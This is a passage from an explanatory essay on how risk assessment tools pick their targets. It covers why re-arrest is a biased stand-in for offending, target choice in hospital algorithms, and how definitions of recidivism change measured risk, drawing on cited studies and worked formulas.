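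Reports used in court can blur the difference between being re-arrested and committing another crime. In *State v. Loomis*, the report prepared for the sentencing judge stated that COMPAS predicts whether people with a similar history are likely to "commit another crime" within two years, as quoted in the defence's *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (Rosenberg, 2015). Good predictions of re-arrest would support that claim only if arrests were a good guide to crimes.

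### Why accuracy on held-out cases cannot help

Testing a model on cases held back from training is a good way to detect whether it has memorised chance patterns in its training data, but it cannot reveal a bad target when the held-out labels contain the same errors as the training labels.

Suppose a county has two neighbourhoods of equal size, North and South, and 40 per cent of the people released in each go on to offend. Police arrest half of the offenders in North and a quarter of those in South, and never arrest anyone innocent, so the arrest rates are 20 per cent and 10 per cent. One model predicts these arrest rates exactly, and another predicts the offending rates exactly. The table gives the average squared difference between each model's prediction and what happened, counting an arrest or offence as 1 and its absence as 0, so smaller numbers are better.

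| Model's prediction | Error measured against arrests | Error measured against offences |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in North, 10% in South | 0.125 | 0.305 |
| 40% in both | 0.190 | 0.240 |

The county can compute only the column for arrests, so it will pick the model that wrongly treats people in North as twice as risky. In general, if *A* is 1 for an arrest and 0 otherwise, and *p(x)* is the probability of arrest for people with features *x*, then

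$$E\bigl[(f(x) - A)^2\bigr] = E\bigl[(f(x) - p(x))^2\bigr] + E\bigl[p(x)(1 - p(x))\bigr]$$

The last term is the same for every model. The other is smallest when the model's output *f(x)* equals the probability of arrest, and the expression does not include offending. Laurel Eckhouse and colleagues, whom Mulligan and Bamberger quote, write that when the data used to build a tool and the data used to evaluate it both come from the criminal justice system, risk assessments "merely launder that bias".

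A more sophisticated analysis of the same file would not help either. With no false arrests, the probability of arrest is the probability of offending multiplied by the probability that an offender is caught. An arrest rate of 20 per cent in North could mean that 40 per cent offend and police catch half of them, or that 25 per cent offend and police catch four in five. Because both would produce the same arrest records, the county can tell them apart only by learning something about policing or offending from another source, or by assuming it.

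*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for measures of qualities such as novelty and creativity in text. Researchers often turn documents into lists of numbers and treat the distance between two lists as a measure of how novel one document is, but the numbers also reflect topic, style and length. If novelty and these other factors follow independent bell curves of the same width, mixing them, like rotating the axes of a graph, gives a different set of factors that explains the documents exactly as well, so the documents alone cannot show which factor is novelty. The paper suggests starting from examples that experts already agree are high, low or borderline, and checking whether the measure ranks them sensibly. This helps, but the evidence about which factor is novelty then comes from the experts' judgment, not from the documents.

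The county also can't choose between two targets by which one its models predict more accurately. If a model of missed court dates beats a model of violent arrests, the county learns that missed court dates are easier to predict. It might reasonably prefer a target it can predict, since a model that guesses at random is useless, but ease of prediction isn't evidence that missing court is the right measure of how dangerous someone is.

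### Three targets at one hospital

Several targets can also pass the available tests about equally well. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues measured how much the choice matters in that case in *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023). They used a partly synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, and trained a linear regression on each of three targets: total health care costs, avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the number of active chronic illnesses. They then ranked patients outside the training data with each model and selected the top 3 per cent, because the hospital automatically considered patients in that range for its care programme.

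Each model was best at finding patients with high values of its own target, but only by a small margin. The share of total costs, avoidable costs or illnesses that the selected patients accounted for varied by less than five percentage points between models, while the share of selected patients who were Black varied by more than ten points. A hospital that looked only at how much cost or illness each model captured might have thought the choice of target unimportant.

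A hospital could also mix the targets. Watson-Daniels and colleagues put the three predictions on a common scale and took a weighted average:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \alpha_1 \hat{y}_1(x) + \alpha_2 \hat{y}_2(x) + \alpha_3 \hat{y}_3(x)$$

The weights *α* are zero or more and add up to one. With linear regression, averaging the predictions gives the same result as training one model on the average of the targets. The researchers looked for the weights that would select the most Black patients and arrived at 5 per cent on total costs, zero on avoidable costs and 95 per cent on chronic illnesses. The resulting model still identified high-cost patients reasonably well.

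Some public agencies already combine targets. The Allegheny Housing Assessment, which helps decide which homeless people get housing services first, adds up the predicted chances that a person will, within a year, need inpatient mental health care, be booked into jail, or visit an emergency room at least four times. Adding them up is itself a choice, because it gives a jail booking the same weight as inpatient mental health care.

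The researchers also found that, in a smaller subset of the data, nearly 5 per cent of patients were selected under some weights but not others. For comparison, they kept the target fixed and tried slightly less accurate models. This changed the selection for a little over 2 per cent when the target was total costs, and a little over 1 per cent when it was chronic illnesses. Their formulas divide the two kinds of count by different totals, so the exact ratio means little, but they conclude that the choice of target can change who is selected considerably more than the choice among good models of one target.

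When the researchers selected the top 10 per cent of patients, however, more than half of those selected were the same whatever the weights. The hospital could justify choosing those patients without first settling which target was right. Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest that a low share of such stable cases could be a reason to deliberate further, or to be less willing to use a model at all.

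The dataset is partly synthetic and comes from one hospital, so the overlap between targets in a county jail could be larger or smaller. When a county compares the lists that its own candidate targets produce, it could include mixtures of targets in the same way.

### Do consequences count as evidence?

Psychologists disagree about whether a target that passes every other test is less valid if using it does harm. Samuel Messick argued that the consequences of using a measure are a fundamental part of its validity, and Jacobs and Wallach follow him. Part of the reason is that measures change how people understand what they measure. After schools began to judge teachers by their pupils' test scores, some teachers taught to the test. Similarly, officials who see arrests labelled "recidivism" for long enough may come to think of recidivism as arrest.

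Denny Borsboom and colleagues disagree, and keep social consequences out of validity. Their view is attractive because it would be odd to call a thermometer invalid when it correctly reads a patient's temperature as 39 degrees, just because the doctor then prescribes the wrong drug.

In a textbook chapter, Petersen (2024) ties validity to the interpretation of scores for a proposed use, so a score could be valid for one purpose but not another. This mattered in the *Loomis* case, where the report to the judge warned that risk scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether to imprison someone. The judge still cited the risk assessment among the reasons for ruling out probation. Evidence that COMPAS helps choose people for treatment would not have shown that it was fit for that decision.

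If Messick is right, validating a target requires judging whether its effects are acceptable, so almost by definition facts alone can't select one. This argument settles little, because anyone who thinks the choice is technical will object that Messick's definition of "validity" already includes the policy question.

The narrower view is a fairer test of the claim. If a study showed beyond doubt that felony arrests track offending better than any other record does, felony arrest would be the most valid measure of offending, and a county that used another record to measure it would be making a factual mistake. But the study could not establish which offences justify jail. On this view, the county would still have to make that value judgment after the validation.

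The dispute therefore affects whether the choice is policy less than it affects what an agency may conclude when a vendor calls a tool "validated". On Messick's view, a validation study that ignores consequences is incomplete. On the narrower view, the study may be complete but is not enough to justify using the tool. Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue about values openly instead of hiding them in mathematics. The narrower usage may serve that aim better because it separates findings of fact from decisions about what to do.

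### Ruling targets out

None of these tests can begin until someone has defined the construct, and people often skip that step. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise with 37 students who had all taken at least one class in machine learning. In the team working on organ transplants, some described the task as deciding who should receive an organ, and others as predicting who would receive one at a given hospital. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) reports that people who design tests of unfairness in systems that generate text or images often fail to spell out what they mean by unfairness, which can make their measures invalid.

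Evidence can rule out some targets once the hospital has defined its aim. If it wants to help the patients with the greatest medical need, the comparison with their actual health is a strong reason to drop total costs as the target. Avoidable costs would still be reasonable for a programme meant to keep people out of the emergency room, and chronic illnesses for one meant for the sickest patients. The hospital cannot determine which of these programmes it is running by collecting more data about patients.

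Evidence could sometimes be enough to identify a single best target. People would have to agree on the construct, researchers would need an independent record of it for at least a sample of cases, and one candidate would have to match that record best for every group that mattered. A hospital that wants to find undiagnosed diabetes could come close, because it can give a sample of people a blood test. A county that wants to predict danger has no such test, and its residents may not agree on what danger is. Good studies could still show how many offenders each candidate record misses and how many innocent people it includes. If one record misses fewer offenders but another includes fewer innocent people, the county has to decide which mistake is worse.

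## Arrest as a stand-in for crime

An arrest record can be wrong about a person in two ways. It can miss an offence, and it can include someone who did nothing. A short formula covers both. Let *p* be the chance that a person offends during the follow-up period, *a* the chance that police arrest someone who offends, and *b* the chance that they arrest someone who doesn't. Then

$$P(\text{arrest}) = a\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

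Suppose two people each have a 50 per cent chance of offending, and police never arrest the innocent. Police catch 60 per cent of offenders where the first person lives and 40 per cent where the second lives, so their chances of arrest are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. A model that predicts arrest perfectly will rate the first person as 50 per cent riskier, though both are equally likely to offend. It can also rank people in the wrong order. Someone in the first area with a 40 per cent chance of offending would score 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is higher than the second person's 0.20.

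The two scores differ only if the features reveal who is policed more. If they don't, and the two kinds of people are equally common, the model will give everyone 0.25. Leaving out home addresses does not guarantee equal scores, because the number of past arrests also depends on how closely police were watching.

The right-hand side of the formula can be written as *b* + (*a* − *b*)*p*. If *a* and *b* are the same for everybody, and *a* is larger, then a higher chance of offending always means a higher chance of arrest. The scores will be too low if police miss most offences, but they will still rank people correctly. A county that wants to rank defendants should therefore worry more about whether *a* and *b* vary between kinds of people than about how many offences police miss.

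Few researchers now treat arrest as a straightforward measure of crime. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), which tests whether recidivism models do more than pick out defendants under 25, accepts re-arrest as a proxy, but only a "highly qualified" one. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that COMPAS, by predicting re-arrest, incorporates social biases that distort the relationship between offending and arrest. For some offences, there is good evidence that arrest data overstate how dangerous Black defendants are, but for others they seem to understate it.

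### Drugs and driving

To estimate *a*, researchers need a record of offending that does not come from the police. For drugs, they can use the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which asks Americans every year about their own drug use. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) combines the survey with census data to estimate the number of days of marijuana use among Black and White residents of each county. It then calculates the number of recorded incidents per day of use for each group. In about 70 per cent of the 2,083 counties with data for 2017 to 2019, the rate for Black residents was more than twice the rate for White residents.

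The disparity shrank when Butcher and colleagues counted days of buying marijuana in public instead of days of use. Only 574 counties then had a ratio above two, and 137 had a ratio below a half. Among men aged 18 to 25 and above the poverty line, Black users bought marijuana on an average of ten days a month and White users on seven. On their last purchase, 35 per cent of the Black users had bought in public, against 20 per cent of the White users. Some of the disparity therefore probably comes from where and how people buy.

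This helps to explain the disparity, but it doesn't make arrest an accurate label for offending. Two people who smoke equally often still have different chances of arrest if one buys in a park and the other from a friend at home. The same problem arises in a long dispute about drug arrests in Seattle. One study found that race-neutral factors could not explain the disparities, while another attributed them to police sending more officers to areas with more crime. Under either explanation, *a* was higher for some offenders than for others, and a model trained on the arrests would learn the difference.

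Speeding is easier to study, because phones and cars can record it whether or not a police officer is watching. In *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*, Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) used data from about 25 million trips in ten American cities. The data gave the share of driving time spent at least 15 kilometres per hour over the limit in each police beat, the area that one patrol covers. This share had almost no correlation with the racial make-up of the beat (0.04). They then compared it with nearly 800,000 police stops for speeding.

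After adjusting for driving behaviour, a beat where 75 per cent of residents were non-White had on average about 20 per cent more stops than a beat where 75 per cent were White, but the difference varied widely between cities. The same comparison, using the researchers' coefficients for single cities, gives nearly three times as many stops in Mesa, Arizona, and only a little over half as many in Houston. This seems to be partly because police do most of their speed enforcement in a few places. In each city, areas with a tenth of the population accounted for between 56 and 76 per cent of the stops, so where police park a few patrol cars can shift stops from one group to another.

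Cai and colleagues measured drivers' speed but did not know their race. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) covers both for 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33 per cent more likely to get a speeding citation than White drivers travelling at the same speed. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025) reports that the researchers found no discernible difference in how the groups drove. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago cautions that the result may not hold outside Florida or for people who don't drive for Lyft.

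The two driving studies show that enforcement can differ substantially even when behaviour is similar, and the comparison of cities shows that a correction estimated in Mesa would increase the error if applied in Houston. Neither study measures the error in a risk tool's labels, because both concern speeding tickets rather than arrests.

### Violent crime

Many researchers have hoped that arrests for violence would be a fairer measure of crime. Police have less discretion over arrests for serious assault than for drug possession. In surveys, victims also describe offenders whose racial composition roughly matches that of people arrested for violence. For reasons like these, some validation studies check risk tools only against arrests for violence.

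Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this idea with police records from 16 states from 2007 to 2016. The records come from the National Incident-Based Reporting System, through which police forces send the FBI details of each crime they know about, including those that led to no arrest. The researchers kept about 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White, and calculated how often police arrested the offender.

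| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

White offenders were more likely to be arrested for every offence, though the gaps for murder and rape were small. The pattern for marijuana is the opposite.

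Geography explains much of the gap in arrest rates between Black and White offenders. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26 per cent of simple assaults, and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In Nashville and its surrounding area, police made an arrest in 54 per cent, and 57 per cent of the offenders were Black. Police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates within each place, but when the two places are combined, the arrest rate is 15 percentage points lower for Black offenders because so many of them were in Memphis. Memphis accounted for about half of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders, but only 5 per cent of those by White offenders. Detroit had a similar effect on Michigan's figures.

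Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for why police forces that deal with more Black offenders tend to make fewer arrests. Police may put less effort into less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, as most victims of Black offenders are. Or people in the areas these forces cover may trust the police less, often with reason, and be less willing to help them find a suspect. Differences in how forces record crimes could also play a part, as could local laws that require an arrest after domestic violence. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

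The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of race on arrest by adjusting for the weapon, the victim's injuries, the relationship between victim and offender, and many other factors. The estimates were mostly small, varied with the sample, and sometimes changed sign. White offenders tended to face a higher chance of arrest than similar Black offenders when the victim was White, but this pattern weakened or reversed when the victim was Black. No single estimate would therefore be safe to build into a risk tool.

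Suppose Tennessee trained a tool on its own arrests for simple assault. A person with a 40 per cent chance of committing a simple assault would have about a 10 per cent chance of arrest in Memphis and a 22 per cent chance in Nashville. If the tool's inputs distinguished the two cities even roughly, it would underestimate the risk posed by people in Memphis, most of them Black, relative to people in Nashville. Some of the resulting harm would fall on their victims, who are mostly Black too.

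### A bias that changes direction

Many tools predict any new arrest, which puts drug offences and assaults under one label. The errors from using arrests to measure each offence then partly cancel, and the direction of the remaining error depends on how hard police pursue each offence.

In this example, two groups of 100 people behave identically. In each group, 50 people use drugs during the follow-up period and 20 commit a simple assault. The arrest rates for assault are those Fogliato and colleagues found, 43 per cent for Black offenders and 57 per cent for White offenders. The drug figures are invented, but in both cases Black users are twice as likely to be arrested.

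| | Arrests among 100 Black people | Arrests among 100 White people |
|---|---|---|
| Strict drug enforcement (20% and 10% of users arrested) | 10 for drugs + 8.6 for assault = 18.6 | 5 for drugs + 11.4 for assault = 16.4 |
| Light drug enforcement (4% and 2% of users arrested) | 2 for drugs + 8.6 for assault = 10.6 | 1 for drugs + 11.4 for assault = 12.4 |

Arrests make the Black group look more dangerous under strict enforcement and less dangerous under light enforcement, although people's behaviour is the same in both cases. A police chief who didn't know the county used a model could reverse the bias in its next one by telling officers to stop enforcing marijuana laws.

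This makes a simple correction risky. A developer who had read only about drug arrests might lower every Black defendant's score by a few points, which could make the scores more accurate for drug offences but less accurate for assault. Fogliato and colleagues warn that a correction that ignores how race, offending and arrest are related may increase a tool's disparities.

Differences in arrest rates between offences can matter more than differences between races. The tables of arrest rates suggest that a model that predicts arrest will give a man likely to commit rape a much lower risk score than a man equally likely to commit an aggravated assault. Fogliato and colleagues point out that this could lead judges to be too lenient with sex offenders.

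### Offences that never reach the police

The arrest rates for violence cover only crimes that police know about. Many victims never report the crime, so the true value of *a* is lower than these rates. The full chance of arrest is the share of offences that reach the police multiplied by the share of those that lead to an arrest.

The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* (2025) gives the share of crimes reported to the police. The NCVS, or National Crime Victimization Survey, asks a sample of Americans about crimes against them, whether or not they told anyone. Fogliato and colleagues give arrest rates for all incidents in the 16 states they studied, including incidents with several victims or offenders.

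| Offence | Reported to police | Reported offences that led to arrest | All offences that led to arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rape (including sexual assault in the survey) | 24% | 24% | about 6% |
| Robbery | 73% | 24% | about 18% |
| Aggravated assault | 69% | 50% | about 35% |
| Simple assault | 40% | 50% | about 20% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because it combines figures from different years and places and the two sources define the offences differently, but the differences between offences are large. If one person had a 20 per cent chance of committing rape and another had a 20 per cent chance of committing aggravated assault, their chances of arrest would be about 1 per cent and 7 per cent respectively.

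People who offend often are more likely to be arrested at least once. If the chance of arrest is 6 per cent for each offence, independent of the others, then someone who commits ten offences has a 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46 per cent, chance of at least one arrest. Arrest records therefore capture persistent offenders better than the arrest rates for single offences suggest. This advantage is limited, because criminologists have found a small group who commit more than a hundred crimes a year and have a low chance of arrest for each.

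Willingness to report also varies between places. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews research finding that people are more likely to report a crime if they consider the police just and legitimate. One study it covers found that people in poorer neighbourhoods were less inclined to report, though a later analysis found this only among men. However, Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that crimes with Black victims are generally more likely to be reported.

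That could help to reconcile two findings about violence. Police arrest a smaller share of the Black offenders they know about than of the White offenders, yet Black people make up about the same share of arrests as of the offenders whom victims describe in surveys. If, to take invented rates, police learn of 50 per cent of simple assaults by Black offenders and 40 per cent of those by White offenders, the arrest rates of 43 and 57 per cent give overall chances of arrest of about 22 and 23 per cent. Average *a* would then be nearly the same for both groups, but *a* would still differ greatly between Memphis and Nashville.

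The survey is an imperfect check. *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* (Lohr, 2025) notes that only about 49 per cent of the people selected for it in 2024 responded, and that a smaller sample widened its margins of error. The results also depend on how the questions are worded. In 2024 the Bureau ran an old and a new questionnaire side by side. The old one gave 23.3 violent victimisations per 1,000 people (Tapp and Coen, *Criminal Victimization, 2024*), while the new one gave 28.7 (Truman and Tapp, 2026, *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*). With arrests held fixed, switching to the new questionnaire would lower the estimate of *a* by almost a fifth.

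Even less is known about *b*, the chance that police arrest someone who did not offend. Police files do not mark which arrests were mistakes, and Fogliato and colleagues could not remove them from their data, though they cite evidence that wrongful arrests may be a considerable share of arrests even for the most serious crimes. Even a small *b* can greatly distort arrest rates when most people do not offend. If 10 per cent of a group offend, police catch 30 per cent of them, and police also arrest 2 per cent of everyone else, the chance of arrest is 0.030 + 0.018 = 0.048. More than a third of those arrests are of people who did not offend. If *b* were 4 per cent in another neighbourhood, the chance would be 0.066, and a model would rate its residents as considerably more dangerous although they offend no more often.

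The police records also cover only 16 states, which may not resemble the rest. Some forces may leave out incidents that led to no arrest, which would inflate their arrest rates. The records count nearly all Hispanic people as White, so a difference between Hispanic and other White offenders would not show. These problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but they probably don't account for the larger differences between offences, which also appear when the researchers include incidents with several people.

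### Arrest histories in existing tools

Arrests also enter a tool through its features, because most tools give a person points for a criminal record. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how this affects four tools whose formulas are public. They calculated scores for a sample of 10,000 people from the court records of Harris County, Texas, then matched Black and White people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records. Their scores differed only a little.

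A comparison like this assumes that people with similar arrest records have committed similar crimes. To avoid that assumption, the researchers estimated how many crimes were missing from the records. They used the survey of drug use for drug offences and drunk driving, and the survey of victims for violence and theft. If a group has 50 arrests for an offence and the surveys imply that 5 per cent of such offences lead to arrest, the group committed about 1,000 of them, so 950 are missing. The researchers assigned the missing crimes at random within each group, giving people already arrested for that offence a higher chance of receiving one. They then matched people again, using estimated crimes instead of arrests.

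| Tool | Black–White gap, matched on arrests | Black–White gap, matched on estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The figures are percentage points of each tool's full range, and Black people had the higher scores in every case. The gap widens because a Black person and a White person with the same estimated number of crimes tend to have different numbers of arrests. Matching people on arrests hides this difference. Checking a model on held-out labels has a similar problem, because the error is in the measure used for testing as well as in the tool.

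The numbers depend on strong assumptions. Zilka and colleagues applied national arrest rates to a single county, and nobody knows how unrecorded crimes are distributed. Their main result also assigns all the estimated crimes to people who have been arrested at some point, which can't be quite right. When they varied these assumptions, the gap between Black and White people changed in size but persisted throughout. The results for Hispanic people were too unstable to support a conclusion.

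The meaning of the second column also depends on which crimes should count. Very few instances of drug use lead to arrest, so drug offences probably make up many of the crimes that the researchers added. Someone who thinks a bail decision should depend on violence might not want to match defendants on how often they smoked marijuana, and the gap could be quite different if only violent crimes were counted. Zilka and colleagues recommend that developers consider giving less weight to arrests for offences, such as drug possession, where the chance of arrest varies a lot between groups.

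### Correcting the scores

If a county knew *a* and *b* for each kind of person, it could work backwards from the chance of arrest to the chance of offending:

$$p = \frac{P(\text{arrest}) - b}{a - b}$$

For the two people at the start, this gives 0.30 / 0.6 and 0.20 / 0.4, which both correctly equal 0.5. But the answer is very sensitive to *a*. If the county knows only that police catch between 40 and 80 per cent of offenders like the first person, that person's chance of offending could be anything from 37.5 to 75 per cent.

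Better police data would still leave out crimes that nobody reported. The national records that Fogliato and colleagues used have this gap and also cannot link incidents involving the same offender, so they cannot show how many offences a person commits before an arrest. Long-term studies that ask people about their own crimes can show this, but they have mostly followed young people in particular places, such as Philadelphia and Maricopa County in Arizona. Whether their results apply to a 40-year-old in another state is unknown.

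Another approach is to combine several imperfect records. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes a method for cases where the true label is unavailable but there are at least three error-prone ones, for example from different human readers or language models. Methods of this kind usually estimate each label's reliability from the pattern of agreement among them, so they need labels that are not all wrong in the same cases. A county's records of arrests, charges and convictions don't meet this condition. All three miss anyone the police never caught, so their agreement would make them look more reliable than they are.

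Mikhaeil and colleagues take a more general approach, which they used to correct for undiagnosed diabetes. They treat the true outcome as hidden and model how it produces the recorded one. Where the data cannot determine part of the model, the user supplies a range of plausible values, and the predictions reflect that uncertainty. Mikhaeil and colleagues think the true crime rate cannot be established from data, so for crime the range would have to come from someone's beliefs about policing.

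Their method is still useful when nobody can agree on those beliefs, because a county can try several and see whose scores change. But a correction that depends on race requires the tool to treat people differently by race, which Mikhaeil and colleagues note could violate American law. Deciding how to correct the scores is therefore much the same kind of choice as picking the target.

### When a better forecast of arrests is a worse forecast of crime

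A county that cannot estimate *a* and *b* can still choose which features to leave out of its model. Some features, such as neighbourhood, can improve predictions of arrest. A theorem by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues shows when including such a feature makes predictions of offending worse.

Let *Y* be the true outcome, offending, and *A* the recorded one, arrest. *X* is the features already in the model and *Z* is the neighbourhood. Write *f_X* for the best prediction of arrest from *X* alone, and *f_XZ* for the best prediction from *X* and *Z* together. In a slightly rearranged form, the theorem gives the change in squared error when the model gains *Z*:

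$$E\bigl[(f_{XZ}-Y)^2\bigr] - E\bigl[(f_X-Y)^2\bigr] = E\bigl[\text{Var}(f_{XZ}\mid X)\bigr] - 2\,E\bigl[\text{Cov}(f_{XZ},\,Y\mid X)\bigr]$$

The variance term measures how far neighbourhood moves the scores of people who are otherwise alike. It is never negative, so moving the scores makes the model worse unless the covariance term offsets it. The covariance term measures whether the scores move in the same direction as actual offending. If they move in the opposite direction, or in a way unrelated to offending, the whole expression is positive and the model gets worse. A move in the right direction helps only if the covariance is more than half the variance.

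In both North and South, the two neighbourhoods from the discussion of held-out cases, 40 per cent of people offend, but the arrest rates are 20 and 10 per cent. Without neighbourhood, the model predicts 15 per cent for everyone. With it, the model predicts 20 per cent in North and 10 per cent in South. Adding neighbourhood lowers the model's error against arrests from 0.1275 to 0.125 but raises its error against offences from 0.3025 to 0.305. This increase equals the variance of the scores, 0.0025, because neighbourhood is unrelated to offending here and the covariance is zero. Both changes are small relative to the error both models share from predicting far too little crime in both neighbourhoods.

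In practice *X* usually includes past arrests, and this can make the covariance negative, because of two people with the same record, the one under heavier policing has probably offended less. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of this. Behaviour partly persists over time, and both behaviour and the level of policing affect arrests. All quantities are on a standard scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

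$$\text{behaviour} = \beta \times \text{policing} + \text{noise}$$

$$\text{arrests} = 0.4 \times \text{policing} + 0.4 \times \text{behaviour} + \text{noise}$$

When *β*, the correlation between policing and behaviour, is zero, the equations imply that among people with the same past arrests, each extra unit of policing is associated with 0.37 more units of future arrests and 0.08 fewer units of future offending. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input will therefore raise the scores of people in more heavily policed areas when it should lower them.

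Leaving neighbourhood out can be the better choice even if *β* is above zero, as it may well be if police go where the crime is. With these values, the theorem implies that the model without neighbourhood predicts offending more accurately as long as *β* is below about 0.38. The model with neighbourhood exaggerates how much more crime heavily policed areas have, so including the feature can make predictions less accurate even when the real difference is noticeable.

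The same reasoning applies where police make few arrests, as in Memphis. If two people have identical records but only one lives there, that person has probably committed more assaults. A tool that predicts arrests and uses city as an input would rate that person as the safer of the two.

Dropping neighbourhood from the model is a crude remedy. Mikhaeil and colleagues ran their own method on the same mathematical model, giving it roughly correct values for *β* and for the effect of behaviour on arrests. It predicted offending better than either version of the ordinary model, whatever the value of *β*, and almost as well as a model trained on the true outcome. When they gave it a wrong value for *β*, its errors again varied with neighbourhood. A county with good evidence about policing should therefore keep neighbourhood and correct for it, but a county without that evidence may be safer leaving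 it out.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also ran a simulation based on 25,918 real felony cases from a large American county. One model predicted re-arrest from age and the number of past arrests. Another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The re-arrests were real, but since nobody knew who had actually reoffended, the researchers generated that outcome themselves with the formula

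$$P(\text{offends}) = \text{logit}^{-1}\!\left(-1 - \tfrac{1}{100}\,\text{age} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{past arrests} + \rho Z\right)$$

Here the inverse logit turns any number into a probability, and *Z* is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise. The number *ρ* is the assumed difference in the log-odds of offending between heavily policed districts and others, for people of the same age and arrest record. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the chance of offending is 43 per cent outside a heavily policed district. Inside one, it is 31 per cent if *ρ* is −0.5 and 55 per cent if *ρ* is 0.5.

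The researchers scored each model by how often it would rank a randomly chosen offender above a randomly chosen non-offender. The model without location did better when *ρ* was negative, and the model with location did better when *ρ* was sufficiently positive. Because the arrest records were the same every time, no one could use them to choose between the two models. The simulation shows that a developer who includes location because it improves the forecast of arrests is in effect assuming a value of *ρ*, probably without realising it. It does not show which value is right for this county or any other.

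None of this applies if the error in the label is purely random. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also proved that when the proxy equals the true outcome plus noise independent of all the features, adding a feature never makes the best prediction less accurate for the true outcome. The noise shifts every score by the same average amount, so the usual advice to use all the available data holds.

Missed arrests are not quite noise of this kind, because police can miss only people who have offended. But the advice also holds if *a* and *b* are the same for everyone and *a* is larger. The model's output is then *b* + (*a* − *b*)*p*, and the change in error from adding a feature works out as

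$$-(a-b)\,\bigl(2-(a-b)\bigr)\,E\bigl[\text{Var}(p\mid X)\bigr]$$

where *p* is the chance of offending given all the features, including the new one. This is never positive, so the extra feature helps or at worst does nothing, even if police catch only one offender in twenty. A county could then give its model every column it has, provided that police catch offenders equally often wherever its cases come from. In Memphis and Nashville they did not.

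## Which event counts, and over how long

A county would have to decide what "reoffending" means even if police caught offenders equally often everywhere. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *2018 Update on Prisoner Recidivism*, a measure of recidivism needs a starting event such as release from prison, a measure of failure such as a new arrest, and a follow-up period. Changing any of these changes how risky the same people appear.

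### One group of prisoners, several risks

*Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 34 States in 2012* (2021) is the Bureau of Justice Statistics' most recent national study of people leaving state prisons. The Bureau's online data tool, relaunched in January 2026, still has no newer group (*Introducing the Recidivism Patterns Explorer (RPE), the redesigned PRAT*, 2026). Police arrested 62 per cent of the people in the study within three years of release and 71 per cent within five. Far fewer returned to prison, with 39 per cent doing so within three years and 46 per cent within five in the 21 states with the necessary records, according to the study's opening page, reprinted in LexBlog's *BJS releases notable new recidivism data for 2012 released state prisons* (2021).

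Reconviction rates fall between rearrest and return-to-prison rates, at least for people who had served time for violence. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Females Released from State Prison, 2012–2017* (2023) gives all three measures for this group over five years. Among the men, 66 per cent were arrested again, 49 per cent were convicted again and 43 per cent returned to prison. For the women, the figures were 55, 38 and 27 per cent, so their recidivism rate is about twice as high if the measure is arrest rather than return to prison.

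Antenangeli and Durose (2021) show the effect of the follow-up period in *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 24 States in 2008*, which tracks an earlier group for ten years.

| Measure | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest (24 states) | 43% | 66% | 75% | 82% |
| New arrest that led to a conviction (22 states) | 24% | 48% | 59% | 69% |
| Return to prison (18 states) | 31% | 49% | 55% | 61% |

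Slight differences in which states the rows cover can't explain a range from 24 to 82 per cent. The conviction rate also gets closer to the arrest rate over time, probably mainly because people accumulate arrests, any one of which could lead to a conviction. Those arrested in the first year had about 1.7 arrests each in that year, while those arrested at some point in the ten years had about 6.6 over the whole period. Slow courts are probably not the main reason, because the Bureau counts a conviction if the *arrest* fell within the period.

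A longer period includes more crime, but much of it may be irrelevant to the decision. Keeping someone in prison for another six months will probably do little to prevent an arrest eight years later. A ten-year target would also require a developer to train on people released more than ten years ago, when laws and policing were different.

These choices also change how people rank. Within three years of release, police had arrested 73 per cent of people who had served time for property crimes and 61 per cent of those who had served time for violence. The order reverses when only arrests for violent crimes count, with 20 per cent for the property offenders and 24 per cent for the violent offenders.

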